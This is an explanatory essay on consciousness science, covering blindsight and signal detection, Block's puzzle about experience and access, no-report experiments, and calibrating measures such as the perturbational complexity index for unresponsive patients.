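The cautious observer reports fewer than half as many of the stimuli as the bolder one and gets fewer answers right, but is equally sensitive. A researcher can discover this by also using the answers on blank trials. The measure of sensitivity, d′, is z(stimuli reported) − z(blanks reported), where z is the inverse of Φ. It is 0.5 − (−0.5) = 1 for the bolder observer and −0.5 − (−1.5) = 1 for the cautious one.

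The last row of the table is for a different task, in which the researcher presents the stimulus in one of two intervals and asks which one it was in. Observers can choose the interval with the stronger signal, so it doesn't matter how cautious they are, and both will be right with probability Φ(d′/√2), or 76 per cent. The cautious observer will often be right even when neither signal was strong enough for them to say "yes".

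So people who deny seeing anything but guess better than chance may only be cautious. But the calculation doesn't show that they had a faint experience, because it relates signals to answers and doesn't specify how strong a signal has to be before there is any experience.

### Blindsight

The best-known dispute about this concerns blindsight. The primary visual cortex is an area at the back of the brain, and some people who have lost it on one side say they can't see anything on the opposite side. But when researchers make them guess what is there, they do much better than chance. The most studied patient, known as GY, lost almost all of this area in his left hemisphere after a traffic accident at the age of eight. He says he lost all vision to his right, and that as a boy he used to walk into lamp-posts. Yet in some experiments he has been correct nearly every time about which way something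 on that side was moving.

Most theorists take blindsight to show that people can deliberately use what they see without being aware of it. Phillips (2021), in *Blindsight Is Qualitatively Degraded Conscious Vision*, argues that the patients do have visual experiences but are reluctant to report them because the experiences are so poor and strange.

There is good evidence that GY is cautious. In 1998 Paul Azzopardi and Alan Cowey found that his criterion was about 2 standard deviations above the neutral point, halfway between the means of the two curves. The cautious observer in the table had a criterion 1 standard deviation above it. A person with a d′ of 1 and a criterion as high as GY's would report 7 per cent of stimuli but be right in 76 per cent of forced choices.

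GY's answers also depend on what he is asked to report. When Petra Stoerig and Erhardt Barth asked him to press a button if he saw a bright spot, he hardly ever pressed it for spots on his blind side. When they asked him to press it if he was aware of something, he responded across large parts of the same area. In another experiment, he knew in advance where the spots would appear. At one location he was right on 98 per cent of trials, reported awareness on 65 per cent, and said he was "seeing a lot".

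If GY does have experiences on his blind side, they are not much like ordinary sight. He has compared movement there to a black shadow moving on a black background. He could tell a red patch from a green one almost perfectly, but not when the experimenters uncovered the patch slowly. He was probably responding to how much the sudden change stood out rather than to its colour. Another patient could reach for a light but said it looked "like nothing at all". Phillips thinks this strangeness explains why patients need a strong signal before they call the experience seeing.

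In *Is Blindsight Possible Under Signal Detection Theory?*, Michel and Lau (2021) accept that blindsight patients are sometimes aware of something on the blind side, but doubt that this explains how well they perform on visual tasks. A vague sense that something happened would not help anyone tell a horizontal line from a vertical one. The awareness may not even be visual, since patients may have learned to notice their own eye movements when something appears.

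The two sides disagree even about experiments that seem to favour one of them. In one experiment, a patient known as SL said after each trial whether she had seen the stimulus or guessed. In a second, she rated her experience on a four-level scale. Some of what she had called guesses turned out to include weak experiences, and when she reported no experience, she did no better than chance. This is what Phillips would expect. But Michel and Lau point out that SL performed at chance in four of the five tasks while reporting awareness more than half the time, so whatever she was aware of usually didn't help her answer.

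Michel and Lau's best evidence comes from an experiment by Navindra Persaud and others, who weakened the stimuli on GY's good side until he did equally well on both sides. He reported awareness on 43 per cent of trials on the good side and 3 per cent on the blind side. He was just as willing to bet money on his answers on the blind side, so he didn't report less awareness there simply because he was tired or timid. But his bets on that side were less accurate in predicting whether he was right on a particular trial.

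Phillips replies that people can do equally well by using different information. One driver may know that a traffic light means stop from the lamp's position, while another goes by its colour. GY's experiences on the two sides may likewise differ, and he may set a higher criterion for the less familiar kind. Michel and Lau regard this as ad hoc unless Phillips can find independent evidence of the unfamiliar experiences. They add that people can learn to use very unusual experiences with practice, but GY still couldn't tell very well which of his answers were right after years of experiments.

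In theory, a person's sensitivity in a forced choice should be √2 times their sensitivity in a yes-or-no task. GY's results fitted this for moving stimuli, but with still images he did worse on the yes-or-no task than his forced choices predicted. Azzopardi and Cowey suggested that his criterion was unstable, and Phillips agrees. If a person's criterion varies from trial to trial with a standard deviation of 1, a true d′ of 1 will be measured as 1/√2, or about 0.71. Michel and Lau accept that this may have happened but think it needs explaining, since GY's criterion was stable for movement, which he sometimes says he is aware of. They suggest that he had no conscious experience of the still images to help him keep his criterion steady.

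This dispute stems from a disagreement about what a criterion is. Phillips takes it to be a person's policy about when to say "yes". Michel and Lau think there may also be a perceptual criterion, a level that a signal in the brain must reach before the person experiences anything. Neurons that respond to elephants sometimes fire when there is no elephant, but people don't faintly experience an elephant each time. If GY's injury left him with a very high perceptual criterion, he would say "no" because he experienced nothing, though the signal could still guide his guesses. He would give the same answers if he had faint experiences and a cautious policy.

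Phillips prefers to assume one criterion because it is simpler. Michel and Lau reply that there is independent evidence for the other. In one experiment, researchers shifted the criterion of mice, with little effect on their sensitivity, by altering activity in the primary visual cortex. They made these changes unpredictably from one presentation to the next, probably too fast for the mice to adjust a policy. This is good evidence that a measured criterion can depend on early visual processing, although the mice could not report whether their experience changed.

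Phillips gives good reason not to treat a patient's "no" as proof of unconscious vision, particularly when the patient says "yes" to a slightly different question. His explanation is less convincing for the still, faint images that GY almost never reports seeing, where Michel and Lau can explain the same answers equally well. To decide between the two explanations, researchers would need evidence of GY's experience that doesn't depend on what he is willing to call seeing.

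## Experience that a person cannot report

If researchers could detect experience directly in the brain, it would matter less how cautious GY is about calling something seeing. Another patient, G.K., shows why a brain scan doesn't settle whether someone had an experience. Because of a brain injury, G.K. could identify an object on his left only if there was nothing on his right. When there were objects on both sides, he said he didn't see the one on the left. Geraint Rees and others scanned his brain and found that a region that responds to faces was almost as active when he denied seeing a face on the left as when he reported one.

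G.K. may have experienced the face without knowing it, or activity in that region may not be enough for experience. Either way, he would say that he saw no face. Block, in *Consciousness, accessibility, and the mesh between psychology and neuroscience* (2007), uses this case to introduce what he calls the methodological puzzle, which goes roughly as follows:

1. Researchers find out what people experience from their reports, or from other things they deliberately do.
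2. People can report only what they have access to, so every clear case of experience is also a case of access.
3. Suppose that researchers find some brain activity in all the clear cases, and then find the same activity in someone who lacks access.
4. If access is part of what experience is, that person has only some of what experience requires. If it isn't, the person may well be having the experience.
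5. Reports can't tell us which is true, because every report comes with access.

Strictly speaking, the puzzle is about access, not reports. A completely paralysed person can't report a toothache but can still think about it, and neither side doubts that it hurts. Block also distinguishes what something is from what causes it. A banana can't grow without light, but light isn't one of its ingredients. Similarly, access might help cause an experience without being part of it.

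Some researchers conclude that G.K. did not experience the face, because they take access to be part of experience. Others think he might have, but that no scientific evidence could establish that he did. Block rejects both conclusions. Much of his evidence comes from experiments on what people remember from a brief glimpse.

### Sperling's letter arrays

Psychologists had long known that people who glimpse an array of letters insist that they saw more than they can remember afterwards. Sperling (1960), in *The Information Available in Brief Visual Presentations*, tested this on five people, using cards lit for a twentieth of a second. The largest arrays had twelve letters and digits in three rows of four. When people tried to write down the whole array, they got 4.3 symbols right on average.

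In other trials, Sperling played a high, middle or low tone just after the card went dark, and people wrote down only the top, middle or bottom row. They got about three of the four symbols right. They couldn't know in advance which row he would ask for, so he inferred that about three quarters of every row was available to them when the tone sounded. He multiplied the average score for one row by three to estimate how many symbols were available in the whole array.

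| What people had to write down | Symbols available, out of 12 |
|---|---|
| The whole array | 4.3 |
| One row, with the tone just before the array | 9.8 |
| One row, with the tone as the array vanished | 9.1 |
| One row, with the tone a second later | about 4.6 |

Victor Lamme's group in Amsterdam later found a longer-lasting version of the effect. They showed people eight rectangles for half a second, then a blank screen, then a second array, and asked whether one particular rectangle had turned. If a line marked that rectangle only when the second array appeared, people could keep track of about four rectangles. If the line appeared during the blank, up to a second and a half after the rectangles had vanished, they did as well as if they had kept six or seven.

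These figures measure how much information people had kept, and someone might keep information about a letter without experiencing its shape. As evidence about experience, Block relies on people's reports that they saw all or almost all of the items. On his reading, they experience the specific shape of nearly every letter. But identifying and reporting the letters requires working memory, which holds only about four items. Block calls this overflow, because experience holds more than people can access at one time. He accepts that each letter can be accessed, since people can report whichever row they are asked for if they are asked soon enough.

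Cohen and Dennett offer another reading in *Consciousness cannot be separated from function* (2011). Before the tone, people consciously see a few letters and a vague whole containing other letters they can't identify. The brain stores the identities of those other letters unconsciously until the tone draws attention to one row, which then becomes clear. People can report the vague whole, so they have access to that too.

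On this reading, people are wrong about how much they see. Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache had suggested that this happens because whichever letter people attend to becomes clear, so they assume that all the letters were clear already. Block compares this to thinking that the refrigerator light is always on because it is on whenever you look. People do make mistakes of this kind. In one experiment, a computer tracked readers' eyes and garbled all the text except a few letters to the left of where they were looking and about fifteen to the right. The readers thought the whole page was normal. In a version of Sperling's task, experimenters replaced some of the letters with false ones, and people still said that they saw only letters.

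The false letters are weaker evidence than they seem, because someone can experience an odd shape without noticing that it isn't a letter. Block also points out that people say they see all the letters even when nobody asks them to report any particular one, so the claim doesn't depend on their having just found that they can report whichever one they are asked for. But they could have learned this from a lifetime of looking at things. The behaviour alone doesn't seem to clearly favour either reading.

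### Block's argument from overall fit

Block's way out of the puzzle is to ask which theory best fits all the evidence, from psychology and neuroscience together, instead of looking for a direct test. He compares this to measuring the moon. Astronomers can't check their measurements of its diameter except by making more measurements, but they can build models of the likely errors and keep the ones that predict well. His argument about experience has five steps:

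1. People experience more items than working memory can hold.
2. Groups of neurons in the visual areas at the back of the brain compete, and the winners trigger activity in frontal areas that gives a person access. Some of the losers are almost as strong as the winners.
3. If strong activity at the back of the brain is enough for experience, the losers explain how people can experience more than they can access.
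4. If experience also requires the frontal activity, there is no such explanation.
5. So, other things being equal, we should think that access is not part of experience.

Some evidence supports the second step. Sid Kouider and others told people to watch for a word in capitals and ignore everything else, then showed them a word in lower case. The ignored word strongly activated visual areas but not the frontal groups of neurons. People said they had been aware of it but could hardly identify it.

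The argument depends heavily on the first step. If people in Sperling's experiment experienced a few letters and a vague whole, they didn't experience more than they could access, so there is no overflow to explain. The losing activity could still be the unconscious store from which people retrieve a row when they hear the tone. Both readings then fit the neuroscience about equally well. Block predicts that researchers will find signals looping back to earlier visual areas for the letters people don't access. Cohen and Dennett could accept that result too, as a discovery about how the unconscious store works.

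Block also cites an experiment by Geoffrey Loftus and others, who used a grid of 25 squares with dots in all but one. They flashed twelve of the dots, then the other twelve, and asked people which square was empty. In separate trials, people rated how much the display looked like one complete grid. The more complete it looked, the better people were at finding the empty square. This is good evidence that people can judge how complete a display looks. But they were using the combined pattern to do the task, so the experiment doesn't show that they can judge their experience of letters they never access equally well.

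The argument raises some difficulty for Cohen and Dennett, who have to reject much of what people say about their own experience. They accept that the illusion of seeing more needs an explanation. But even if people are right about how much they see, it doesn't follow that they lack access to any of it. The philosopher Peter Carruthers agrees that experience is rich and that working memory is small, but denies that access requires working memory. He thinks that what people are currently looking at can be widely available in the brain without being in working memory. Schlicht (2012), in *Phenomenal consciousness, attention and accessibility*, also interprets the data in a way that preserves the link between experience and access.

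### The perfect experiment

Cohen and Dennett object more generally to any theory on which experience is separate from functions such as attention, memory and decision-making. They imagine a "perfect experiment" in which surgeons cut every connection from the colour areas of a patient's brain to the areas that perform these functions. Activity within the colour areas remains exactly as it was, and the rest of the visual system works normally.

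When shown a red apple, the patient recognises it but says that it has no colour. Scientists explain that the patient's colour areas are active in just the way that, according to their theory, produces an experience of red. The patient looks again and still denies any experience of colour. This shade of red always made the patient a little tense before the operation, but it no longer does, because emotional reactions are among the functions that the surgeons have cut off.

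If experience depends only on activity in the colour areas, the patient is experiencing red without being able to report it. Cohen and Dennett ask what could disprove this if the patient's sincere and careful denial does not. They also consider connecting the colour areas to a loudspeaker, but this alone wouldn't help, because those areas can't compose a message. Surgeons could connect them to a system that can, and the patient might then report red. But the patient would then have access to the colour, so the report wouldn't show whether the patient experienced red while the colour areas were cut off. Cohen and Dennett conclude that claims about experience separate from function can't be confirmed or refuted, and so are outside science.

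An undetectable experience could still be real, just as water could exist so far away that no signal from it could ever reach us. Block thinks people are too easily tempted to treat consciousness differently, as though there were no facts about it beyond what someone could verify. This is a good reply to anyone who says that the patient can't be experiencing red, but a weaker one to the claim that scientists couldn't find out. We know what distant water would be like because we have studied water nearby, and we are sure that our access to water isn't part of what water is. People disagree about whether access to an experience is part of what experience is.

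The opposite claim, that the patient does not experience red, can't be tested either. Both sides predict that the patient will deny seeing colour, so the denial doesn't support one over the other. If being untestable puts one claim outside science, it puts the other outside too. Cohen and Dennett can say that scientists should ignore such experiences, but that would be a decision about what to study and wouldn't show whether the patient experiences red.

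Phillips (2018), in *The methodological puzzle of phenomenal consciousness*, adds that their argument applies at most to experience with no function at all. Block can make the smaller claim that an experience might affect someone's mood without being available for reasoning or report, or might become available only after further processing. Researchers could study the effects of such an experience even if it was not accessible in the relevant sense.

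### Whether the puzzle can be solved

Researchers would still have to show that any effects they detect are effects of experience. Phillips questions any experiment that seems to show experience without access by accepting what the researchers say about the information in the brain, then denying the assumption they use to infer experience from it. In Sperling's case, he accepts that the visual system briefly holds nine or more symbols but denies that this shows the person experienced them all.

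The method works equally well against the other side. Claire Sergent and others showed people a stimulus and drew attention to its location up to 400 milliseconds after it had gone. With this cue, people said less often that they had seen nothing at all. The researchers concluded that the late cue had made people experience a stimulus they would otherwise have missed. Phillips replies that people could have experienced the stimulus without the cue, and the cue could have kept them from forgetting it before they reported it.

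Experiments with coloured letters have led to a similar stalemate. Zohar Bronfman and others found that people asked to report letters from one row could also judge how varied the colours were in the other rows, apparently without remembering fewer letters. They concluded that people experienced the individual colours. Emily Ward and others then found that most people reported only a general sense of colour, and that people failed to notice when the colours in those other rows changed places. This seems to favour the view that a general sense of colour was all they experienced, but both sides agree that the individual colours don't reach working memory, which alone would explain why people can't report them or detect the change.

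Another approach treats experience like a natural substance. Shea (2012), in *Methodological Encounters with the Phenomenal Kind*, notes that people first identified water as a liquid, but once they knew its underlying nature they could recognise that ice was water too. Researchers might likewise start from reports, discover what reported experiences have in common, and then look for the same thing where there is no report. This is a sensible way to study something whose nature is unknown, but all the starting samples of experience come with access. The search might therefore find the nature of experience together with access, rather than of experience alone, and Phillips doubts that the approach can overcome this problem.

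In *Psychology, Neuroscience, and the Consciousness Dilemma*, Balog argues that scientific evidence can't settle whether experience requires access. If the concept of experience already implies access, no experiment is necessary. If it doesn't, Balog thinks the evidence will leave the question open. *Comments on Ned Block's target article* (2007) accepts Block's conclusion about access to what an experience represents, such as the shape of a letter. But a person might also have access to what the experience is like, and according to the commentary, Block's argument leaves open whether experience requires this kind of access.

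At a conference in 2012, Block bet that researchers would settle within ten years whether experience requires access. Phillips reported six years later that they were no closer to agreement, and recommended humility for the time being. His examples make it hard to see how more experiments of the same kind could solve the puzzle, though he doesn't claim to have proved that it can't be solved.

### Experiments without reports

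Researchers can at least try to separate the brain activity that goes with an experience from the activity involved in reporting it. *No-Report Paradigms* (2015) argues that requiring reports had biased the search for the neural correlates of consciousness for decades. If people press a button whenever they see something, every scan will also include the brain activity involved in deciding and pressing.

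In 2014, Stefan Frässle and others tried to remove this activity from a study of binocular rivalry. When each eye sees a different picture, people usually see one picture for a few seconds and then the other, rather than a mixture, although nothing on the screen has changed. Earlier scans had found frontal activity during these switches. The researchers showed one eye stripes moving left and the other eye stripes moving right. People's eyes tend to drift slowly along with the motion they see and then jump back, so they could tell from the eye movements which stripes a person was seeing.

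Frässle and his colleagues compared trials on which people reported the perceptual switches in binocular rivalry with trials on which they only watched. According to *The exclusionary approach to consciousness*, the frontal activity linked to rivalry almost disappeared when people only watched. The researchers concluded that this activity was related to introspection and action, not perception.

*The No-Report Paradigm* explains that researchers still needed reports, because they first had to establish that the eye movements matched what people said they saw. The match can also fail. *Optokinetic nystagmus reflects perceptual directions in the onset binocular rivalry* describes an experiment in which one eye saw stripes moving horizontally and the other saw stripes moving vertically. People saw one direction or the other, but their eyes moved in the average of the two. *Neither the number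 of feature dimensions nor their task relevance* reports a rivalry study in which the researchers expected the usual eye movements but found no clear trace of them.

Removing the report also doesn't stop subjects from thinking. In later studies, electrodes in the prefrontal cortex picked up which way monkeys saw stripes moving, even though the monkeys didn't have to report anything. Block's *What Is Wrong with the No-Report Paradigm and How to Fix It* (2019) raises the "bored monkey" problem. A monkey that watches stripes for hours may think about the upward motion while it sees the stripes moving up, and about the downward motion when it starts to see them moving down. The electrodes could be picking up these thoughts rather than the experience.

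Block therefore wants experiments in which thinking doesn't change along with perception, and he cites one by Jan Brascamp and others. They showed each eye a different set of moving dots that changed direction every 300 milliseconds. People noticed when their perception switched from one eye's dots to the other's if the two sets had different colours, but if the colours were the same, they couldn't distinguish these switches from the ordinary changes in the dots. Brain scans detected a prefrontal difference only for the noticeable switches.

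Block counts this as some support for the view that perceptual experience doesn't require prefrontal activity, but warns that more sensitive recordings might still find a difference. The experiment also relied on reports to check that people were still seeing one set of dots at a time. Brascamp and his colleagues gave the two eyes different densities of dots and asked how dense the display looked. The answers tended to match one eye's density and not a blend of both. People could report the dots and only failed to notice which changes were switches between eyes, so this isn't a case of experience without access.

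### The P3b wave and later results

Experiments without reports have been more successful at ruling out a particular signal as a sign of consciousness. The P3b is a wave of electrical activity recorded from the scalp about a third of a second or more after a stimulus. Some researchers had taken it as a sign that the person was conscious of the stimulus. Michael Pitts and others showed people two kinds of stimulus and asked them to respond to only one. People later said they had seen both kinds, but only the kind they had to respond to produced a P3b.

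*Neural Correlates of Conscious Motion Perception* objects that Pitts and his colleagues asked about the ignored stimuli only after a block of 600 trials, so people relied on memories that were on average more than five minutes old. In 2020, Michael Cohen and others again found that the P3b disappeared when people saw stimuli without having to report them, but this might have been because people paid less attention and saw less clearly. Chen, Cheng and Hsieh (2022), in *P3b Does Not Reflect Perceived Contrasts*, found that people's experience was indeed poorer when they had no report to make. In a second experiment, however, this difference in experience didn't change the size of the P3b. That makes it more likely that the P3b reflects what people do with a stimulus after seeing it.

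The result rules out the P3b as a general mark of experience but does not resolve Block's puzzle. *Isolating neural correlates of conscious perception* counts people as conscious of the ignored stimuli because they can easily report them when asked. They had access to the stimuli all along but did not use it to report them.

More recent recordings from inside the brain have not settled the role of the prefrontal cortex either. Block's *What does decoding from the PFC reveal about consciousness?* (2024) describes studies in which researchers could use prefrontal activity to identify some high-level features of what a person was seeing, but not low-level ones. The information was present only briefly, even when the person kept seeing the same thing. Researchers have used these results both for and against theories that place experience partly in the prefrontal cortex. The brevity seems to be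 a problem for such theories if an experience lasts as long as the person keeps looking.

Francis Fallon and Michael Pitts question that assumption in *Revisiting the neural correlates of consciousness* (The Transmitter, 2026). They say the field has run into a problem, and suggest that it comes partly from thinking of waking experience as a continuous stream. If experience is less continuous than it seems, a brief signal might be all researchers should expect. But a person asked whether an experience is still there has to attend to it to answer, and doing so may bring it back.

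## Calibrating a measure and applying it to those who cannot report

Researchers could use a brain signal in place of a person's report if they knew that the signal accompanied experience, but they have had to learn that from reports. The people who developed thermometers had a similar problem, because at first they could check an instrument only against their own sense of hot and cold. Some researchers hope to develop a measure of consciousness in the same way.

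### How thermometers became trustworthy

Suppose you want to know whether mercury expands evenly as it warms, so that each extra millimetre in the tube means the same rise in temperature. You would have to compare the mercury's height with the true temperature, which you could find only with a thermometer you already trusted. This is an example of the coordination problem, in which knowing that an instrument tracks a quantity seems to require measurements of that quantity already. *Inventing Temperature* (2004), by the philosopher and historian Hasok Chang, describes how experimenters dealt with it.

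If a mercury thermometer and an alcohol thermometer are each marked 0 in melting ice and 100 in boiling water, and the space between is divided into equal degrees, the alcohol one will read about 44 when the mercury one reads 50. At least one of them must be wrong, but you can't find out which by examining either more closely.

*Explanation, Understanding, and the Methodological Problem in Consciousness Science* (McKilliam, 2025) gives a simplified account of how people began measuring temperature. They noticed that things that felt hotter also made a fluid expand more. The best explanation was that one thing, temperature, caused both. Once they accepted this, they could use the fluid where touch was no help, as with boiling water, and to correct touch where it misled them. For example, lukewarm water feels warm to a cold hand and cool to a hot one, but a thermometer gives the same reading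 in both cases.

Later experimenters corrected the thermometers in turn. In the 1840s Victor Regnault compared types of thermometer without knowing the true temperature, by checking whether thermometers of the same type agreed with one another. Mercury thermometers made from different kinds of glass disagreed at high temperatures, while air thermometers agreed well even when he filled them with air at different densities. This was a good reason to prefer air, though it didn't prove that air expands evenly. Lord Kelvin then defined temperature independently of any particular substance, and physicists used the new theory of thermodynamics to correct the air thermometers.

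Chang calls this process epistemic iteration. Each stage of knowledge builds on the one before and may correct it, although no stage has a secure foundation.

### Starting from reports of seeing

The Perceptual Awareness Scale might serve as a first instrument of this kind for consciousness. After each image, people say whether they had no experience of it, a brief glimpse, an almost clear experience or a clear one. Researchers can compare these ratings with how well people identify the images. It seems a good sign if people who report no experience identify images no better than chance, as happened with the blindsight patient SL, and if accuracy rises with each step up the scale.

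But if people who reported no experience did better than chance, researchers couldn't tell whether the scale was flawed without first settling the old dispute over whether such people see faintly or perceive unconsciously. The philosopher Matthias Michel has argued that the scale therefore has its own coordination problem.

Research on conscious perception assumes that people who can respond meaningfully to something are more likely to be conscious of it than people who can't, and that people can usually tell whether they are conscious of something. Michel also suggests, in a proposal McKilliam discusses, that researchers treat both assumptions as first guesses and use each to correct the other, much as experimenters used touch and expanding fluids to measure temperature.

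McKilliam doubts that this will go smoothly because researchers disagree about how much weight to give each principle. In the dispute over blindsight, for example, Michel gives more weight to what patients say, while Phillips gives more to how well they perform. Such disagreements should disappear as the measures improve if there is only one phenomenon to find, but if there are several, researchers who weigh the principles differently may end up measuring different ones.

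McKilliam illustrates this with Newton's method for finding where a curve crosses the horizontal axis, a comparison that Chang suggested. You guess a point x, draw the tangent to the curve there, and take the place where the tangent meets the axis as your next guess:

next guess = x − f(x) / f′(x)

The curve f(x) = x² − 4, for example, crosses the axis at 2 and −2. If you start at 1, your next guesses are 2.5, 2.05 and 2.0006. Someone who starts at −1 gets −2.5, −2.05 and −2.0006. Both sets of guesses converge, and neither of you gets any sign that there is another answer.

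In the same way, researchers who begin by trusting reports may end up measuring how widely information is available in the brain or how well the brain monitors itself, while those who begin by trusting correct guesses may end up measuring perceptual processing. McKilliam thinks researchers might agree more than they seem to about starting from introspection, but admits that this is speculative.

Early experimenters on heat also treated two things as one. In the eighteenth century, Joseph Black distinguished temperature from quantity of heat after finding that melting ice absorbs a great deal of heat without getting warmer. Researchers might likewise find that "consciousness" covers two or more processes, which would be real progress. But after Black's discovery nobody had to decide which quantity was really heat, whereas people who agreed about every process in GY's brain could still disagree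 about which process was experience.

### The natural kind method

One way to improve on reports is to treat consciousness as a natural kind, meaning things that belong together because of how the world is and not just because of how we sort them. Samples of gold form a natural kind, unlike things that weigh less than a kilogram. Shea proposed an early version of this approach, which was to study experience as people studied water, and McKilliam explains how the approach might work in practice.

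Researchers start with undisputed cases, in which people clearly see something and say so, and look for abilities that are present with the experience and absent without it. One is the ability to override a primed response. If you see the word "table" and have to complete "tab" with any other word, you can easily avoid "table", but if the word flashes by too quickly for you to see it, you may well write it anyway. Another is the ability to realise quickly that a learned pattern no longer holds. A third candidate is the McGurk effect, in which seeing a speaker's lips changes the syllable that people hear.

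A simple explanation of why these abilities go together with conscious experience is that the brain has a distinct way of processing information that both feels like something and makes the abilities possible. Researchers could then look for the same abilities in animals. Suppose they found that fish could override primed responses and adjust quickly when a pattern changed, and that masking the stimulus removed both abilities, as it does in people. McKilliam thinks this would be compelling evidence that fish process information in the way that gives rise to experience in us.

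The method could also correct reports, such as those about mental images. When people who say they have mental images imagine a picture, this affects which of two rival pictures they see first and the size of their pupils. They also react with more fear to frightening stories than people without imagery do, although both groups react alike to frightening pictures. If someone reported vivid images but showed none of these effects, the best explanation might be that the report was wrong.

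This is more promising than relying on a single sign, because one ability might have an unrelated cause. But it has the same weakness as Shea's proposal, since all the starting cases involve access. The fish experiment might therefore show only that fish have something like access.

### The perturbational complexity index

Doctors already use a measure that researchers calibrated on people who could report and then applied to people who couldn't. Casali, Gosseries and colleagues (2013) introduced it in *A Theoretically Based Index of Consciousness Independent of Sensory Processing and Behavior*. They started from the idea that conscious brain activity is integrated, meaning that different areas affect one another, and differentiated, meaning that they don't all do the same thing. This idea is close to integrated information theory, whose founder, Giulio Tononi, was one of the researchers.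 Earlier indices based on the same principle worked only for simple simulated systems or under very restrictive assumptions, and nobody had tested them on a human brain.

Their alternative was to disturb the brain and see how complicated the response was. They call the result the perturbational complexity index, or PCI, and calculate it as follows:

1. Hold a magnetic coil against the head and send a brief pulse that activates a patch of cortex. Repeat this many times and average the responses.
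2. Record the electrical activity on the scalp for the next 300 milliseconds.
3. Estimate where in the cortex the activity came from. Make a table with a row for each location and a column for each moment, entering 1 where there was a significant response and 0 elsewhere.
4. Compress the table, much as a computer compresses a file, and count the distinct patterns needed to rebuild it.
5. Adjust for how many 1s the table contains, so that the index doesn't simply rise with the amount of activity.

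If c is the number of patterns, L the number of entries and p the share of entries that are 1, then:

PCI = c × log₂L / (L × H), where H = −p log₂p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

As an invented example, suppose a table has 100,000 entries and a fifth of them are 1. Then log₂L is 16.6 and H is 0.72. The PCI is 0.46 if the computer needs 2,000 patterns to rebuild the table, and 0.23 if it needs 1,000. A completely random table would have a PCI of about 1.

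A brain can have a low PCI because its response to a pulse stays local or because many areas respond in the same way. When Casali and colleagues stimulated a sleeping volunteer, one pulse produced a brief response that stayed close to the coil. A stronger pulse produced activity across much of the cortex, but many areas did the same thing for a few hundred milliseconds, so the table was large but easy to compress. The PCI was 0.21 and 0.23 in these two sessions, and 0.51 when the same person was awake.

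PCI values ranged from 0.44 to 0.67 in 32 healthy people who were awake, and from 0.12 to 0.31 in deep sleep or under the anaesthetics propofol, midazolam or xenon. One person had a PCI of 0.46 during rapid eye movement sleep and reported a dream on waking. Someone who is dreaming is as unresponsive as someone in deep sleep, so this value should have been low if the index measured only responsiveness.

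In *Stratification of unresponsive patients by an independently validated index of brain complexity*, Casarotto, Comanducci and colleagues (2016) then set a threshold using a benchmark group of 150 people, some healthy and some with brain injuries, who could all report whether they had been conscious. The conscious states included dreaming and ketamine anaesthesia, during which people often have vivid experiences. The threshold, 0.31, separated the conscious states from the unconscious ones without error.

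The researchers next applied the same threshold to patients who couldn't communicate. Some were in a minimally conscious state, occasionally doing something purposeful, such as following an object with their eyes. Others were in a vegetative state, also called unresponsive wakefulness, in which patients open their eyes but show only reflexes. Sinitsyn, Poydasheva and colleagues repeated the test in Moscow in *Detecting the Potential for Consciousness in Unresponsive Patients* (2020). Two members of the original team took part, and the people who calculated the index did not know the patients' diagnoses.

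| Patients | Above 0.31 in 2016 | Above 0.31 in Moscow |
|---|---|---|
| Minimally conscious | 36 of 38 | 11 of 12 |
| Vegetative or unresponsive | 9 of 43 | 4 of 11 |

The two studies agree well on minimally conscious patients, which is good evidence that other hospitals with the right equipment could get similar results. According to *Clinical utility and prospective of TMS–EEG*, a review by an international group of experts, the index requires at least 60 electrodes and complex analysis, though a simpler version detected 91.9 per cent of minimally conscious patients.

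The perfect score on the benchmark is a little less impressive than it seems, because Casarotto and colleagues chose the threshold that best separated these same people, which was bound to produce a good score. Even a threshold fixed in advance could make no mistakes among 150 people and still have a true error rate of up to about 2 per cent. The benchmark also depends on what people remembered afterwards. If they often forgot their experiences, a low PCI might go with experiences that leave no memory, and some of the patients below the threshold might be having such experiences.

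The 13 unresponsive patients with high values are the most important cases and the hardest to interpret. Casarotto and colleagues say these patients may have a capacity for consciousness that their behaviour doesn't show. But an injured brain might also respond in a complex way without any experience. The benchmark partly addresses this because it included people with brain injuries, but those people could communicate. In Moscow, the researchers knew how seven of the patients with high values were doing six months later. Four minimally conscious patients had begun to communicate, one unresponsive patient had become minimally conscious, and two others had not improved. These outcomes don't include any patient with a low value, so we can't tell from them whether the index predicted recovery.

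### Following commands without moving

Other researchers look for patients who can follow instructions in their heads. In 2006 Adrian Owen and others scanned a woman who seemed to be in a vegetative state. They asked her at different times to imagine playing tennis and walking through her house. The first instruction produced activity in an area involved in planning movement, and the second in areas involved in navigation. Healthy volunteers showed the same two patterns. Her brain activity also lasted for the half-minute until she was told to rest, so it is unlikely to have been just an automatic reaction to the word "tennis".

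In 2024 Yelena Bodien and others reported on 241 patients who did not respond to commands at the bedside. About a quarter of them, or roughly 60, followed commands when researchers looked for the response in brain scans or electrical recordings. Some may have passed by chance, but a false alarm rate of 5 per cent would account for only about 12.

The reasoning is like that of the anaesthetist who asks a patient to squeeze with a free hand, except that the scanner takes the place of the hand:

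1. The patient's brain activity changes in the way the instruction asks for, and keeps doing so for as long as it should.
2. The best explanation is that the patient understands the instruction and is deliberately following it.
3. Anyone who deliberately follows an instruction in this way is conscious.
4. So the patient is conscious.

The experiment supports the first two steps, but the third is an assumption. Researchers have some reason to accept it, since Tal and Mudrik found no sign that people could follow a hidden instruction to add two numbers. If people can't follow so simple an instruction unconsciously, a patient is unlikely to be able to imagine a tennis match unconsciously for half a minute. But those volunteers did not consciously perceive the instruction, so their failure doesn't show what an injured brain can do with an instruction spoken aloud. Like the squeeze, the test is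 also more direct evidence of access than of experience, though few people would hesitate to infer experience in a patient who could answer questions by imagining tennis for "yes".

A conscious patient may fail the test because they are deaf, cannot understand speech, or are asleep during the scan. PCI doesn't depend on hearing or language, so it may detect consciousness in some of these patients.

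### Whether anything could confirm such a measure

Regnault learned from comparing thermometers without knowing the true temperature. Researchers can similarly compare PCI with command following and other signs of consciousness. In Moscow, for instance, the only unresponsive patient with near-normal electrical brain activity at rest also had a high PCI, and was the one who later improved. A single case proves very little, but many such cases would make it more likely that the measures have a common cause.

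Love (2026), in *Consciousness, AI, and the Limits of Scientific Explanation*, thinks no amount of agreement would be enough. Science describes the world from no particular point of view, while an experience exists only from the point of view of the person who has it. Love notes that no biological test can prove or disprove that another person is in pain, so researchers still check such tests against what people say, which they can't do when there is nobody to ask. Integrated information theory, for example, implies that a suitably connected power grid could have a higher phi than a human brain, and Love asks how anyone could find out whether the grid was conscious.

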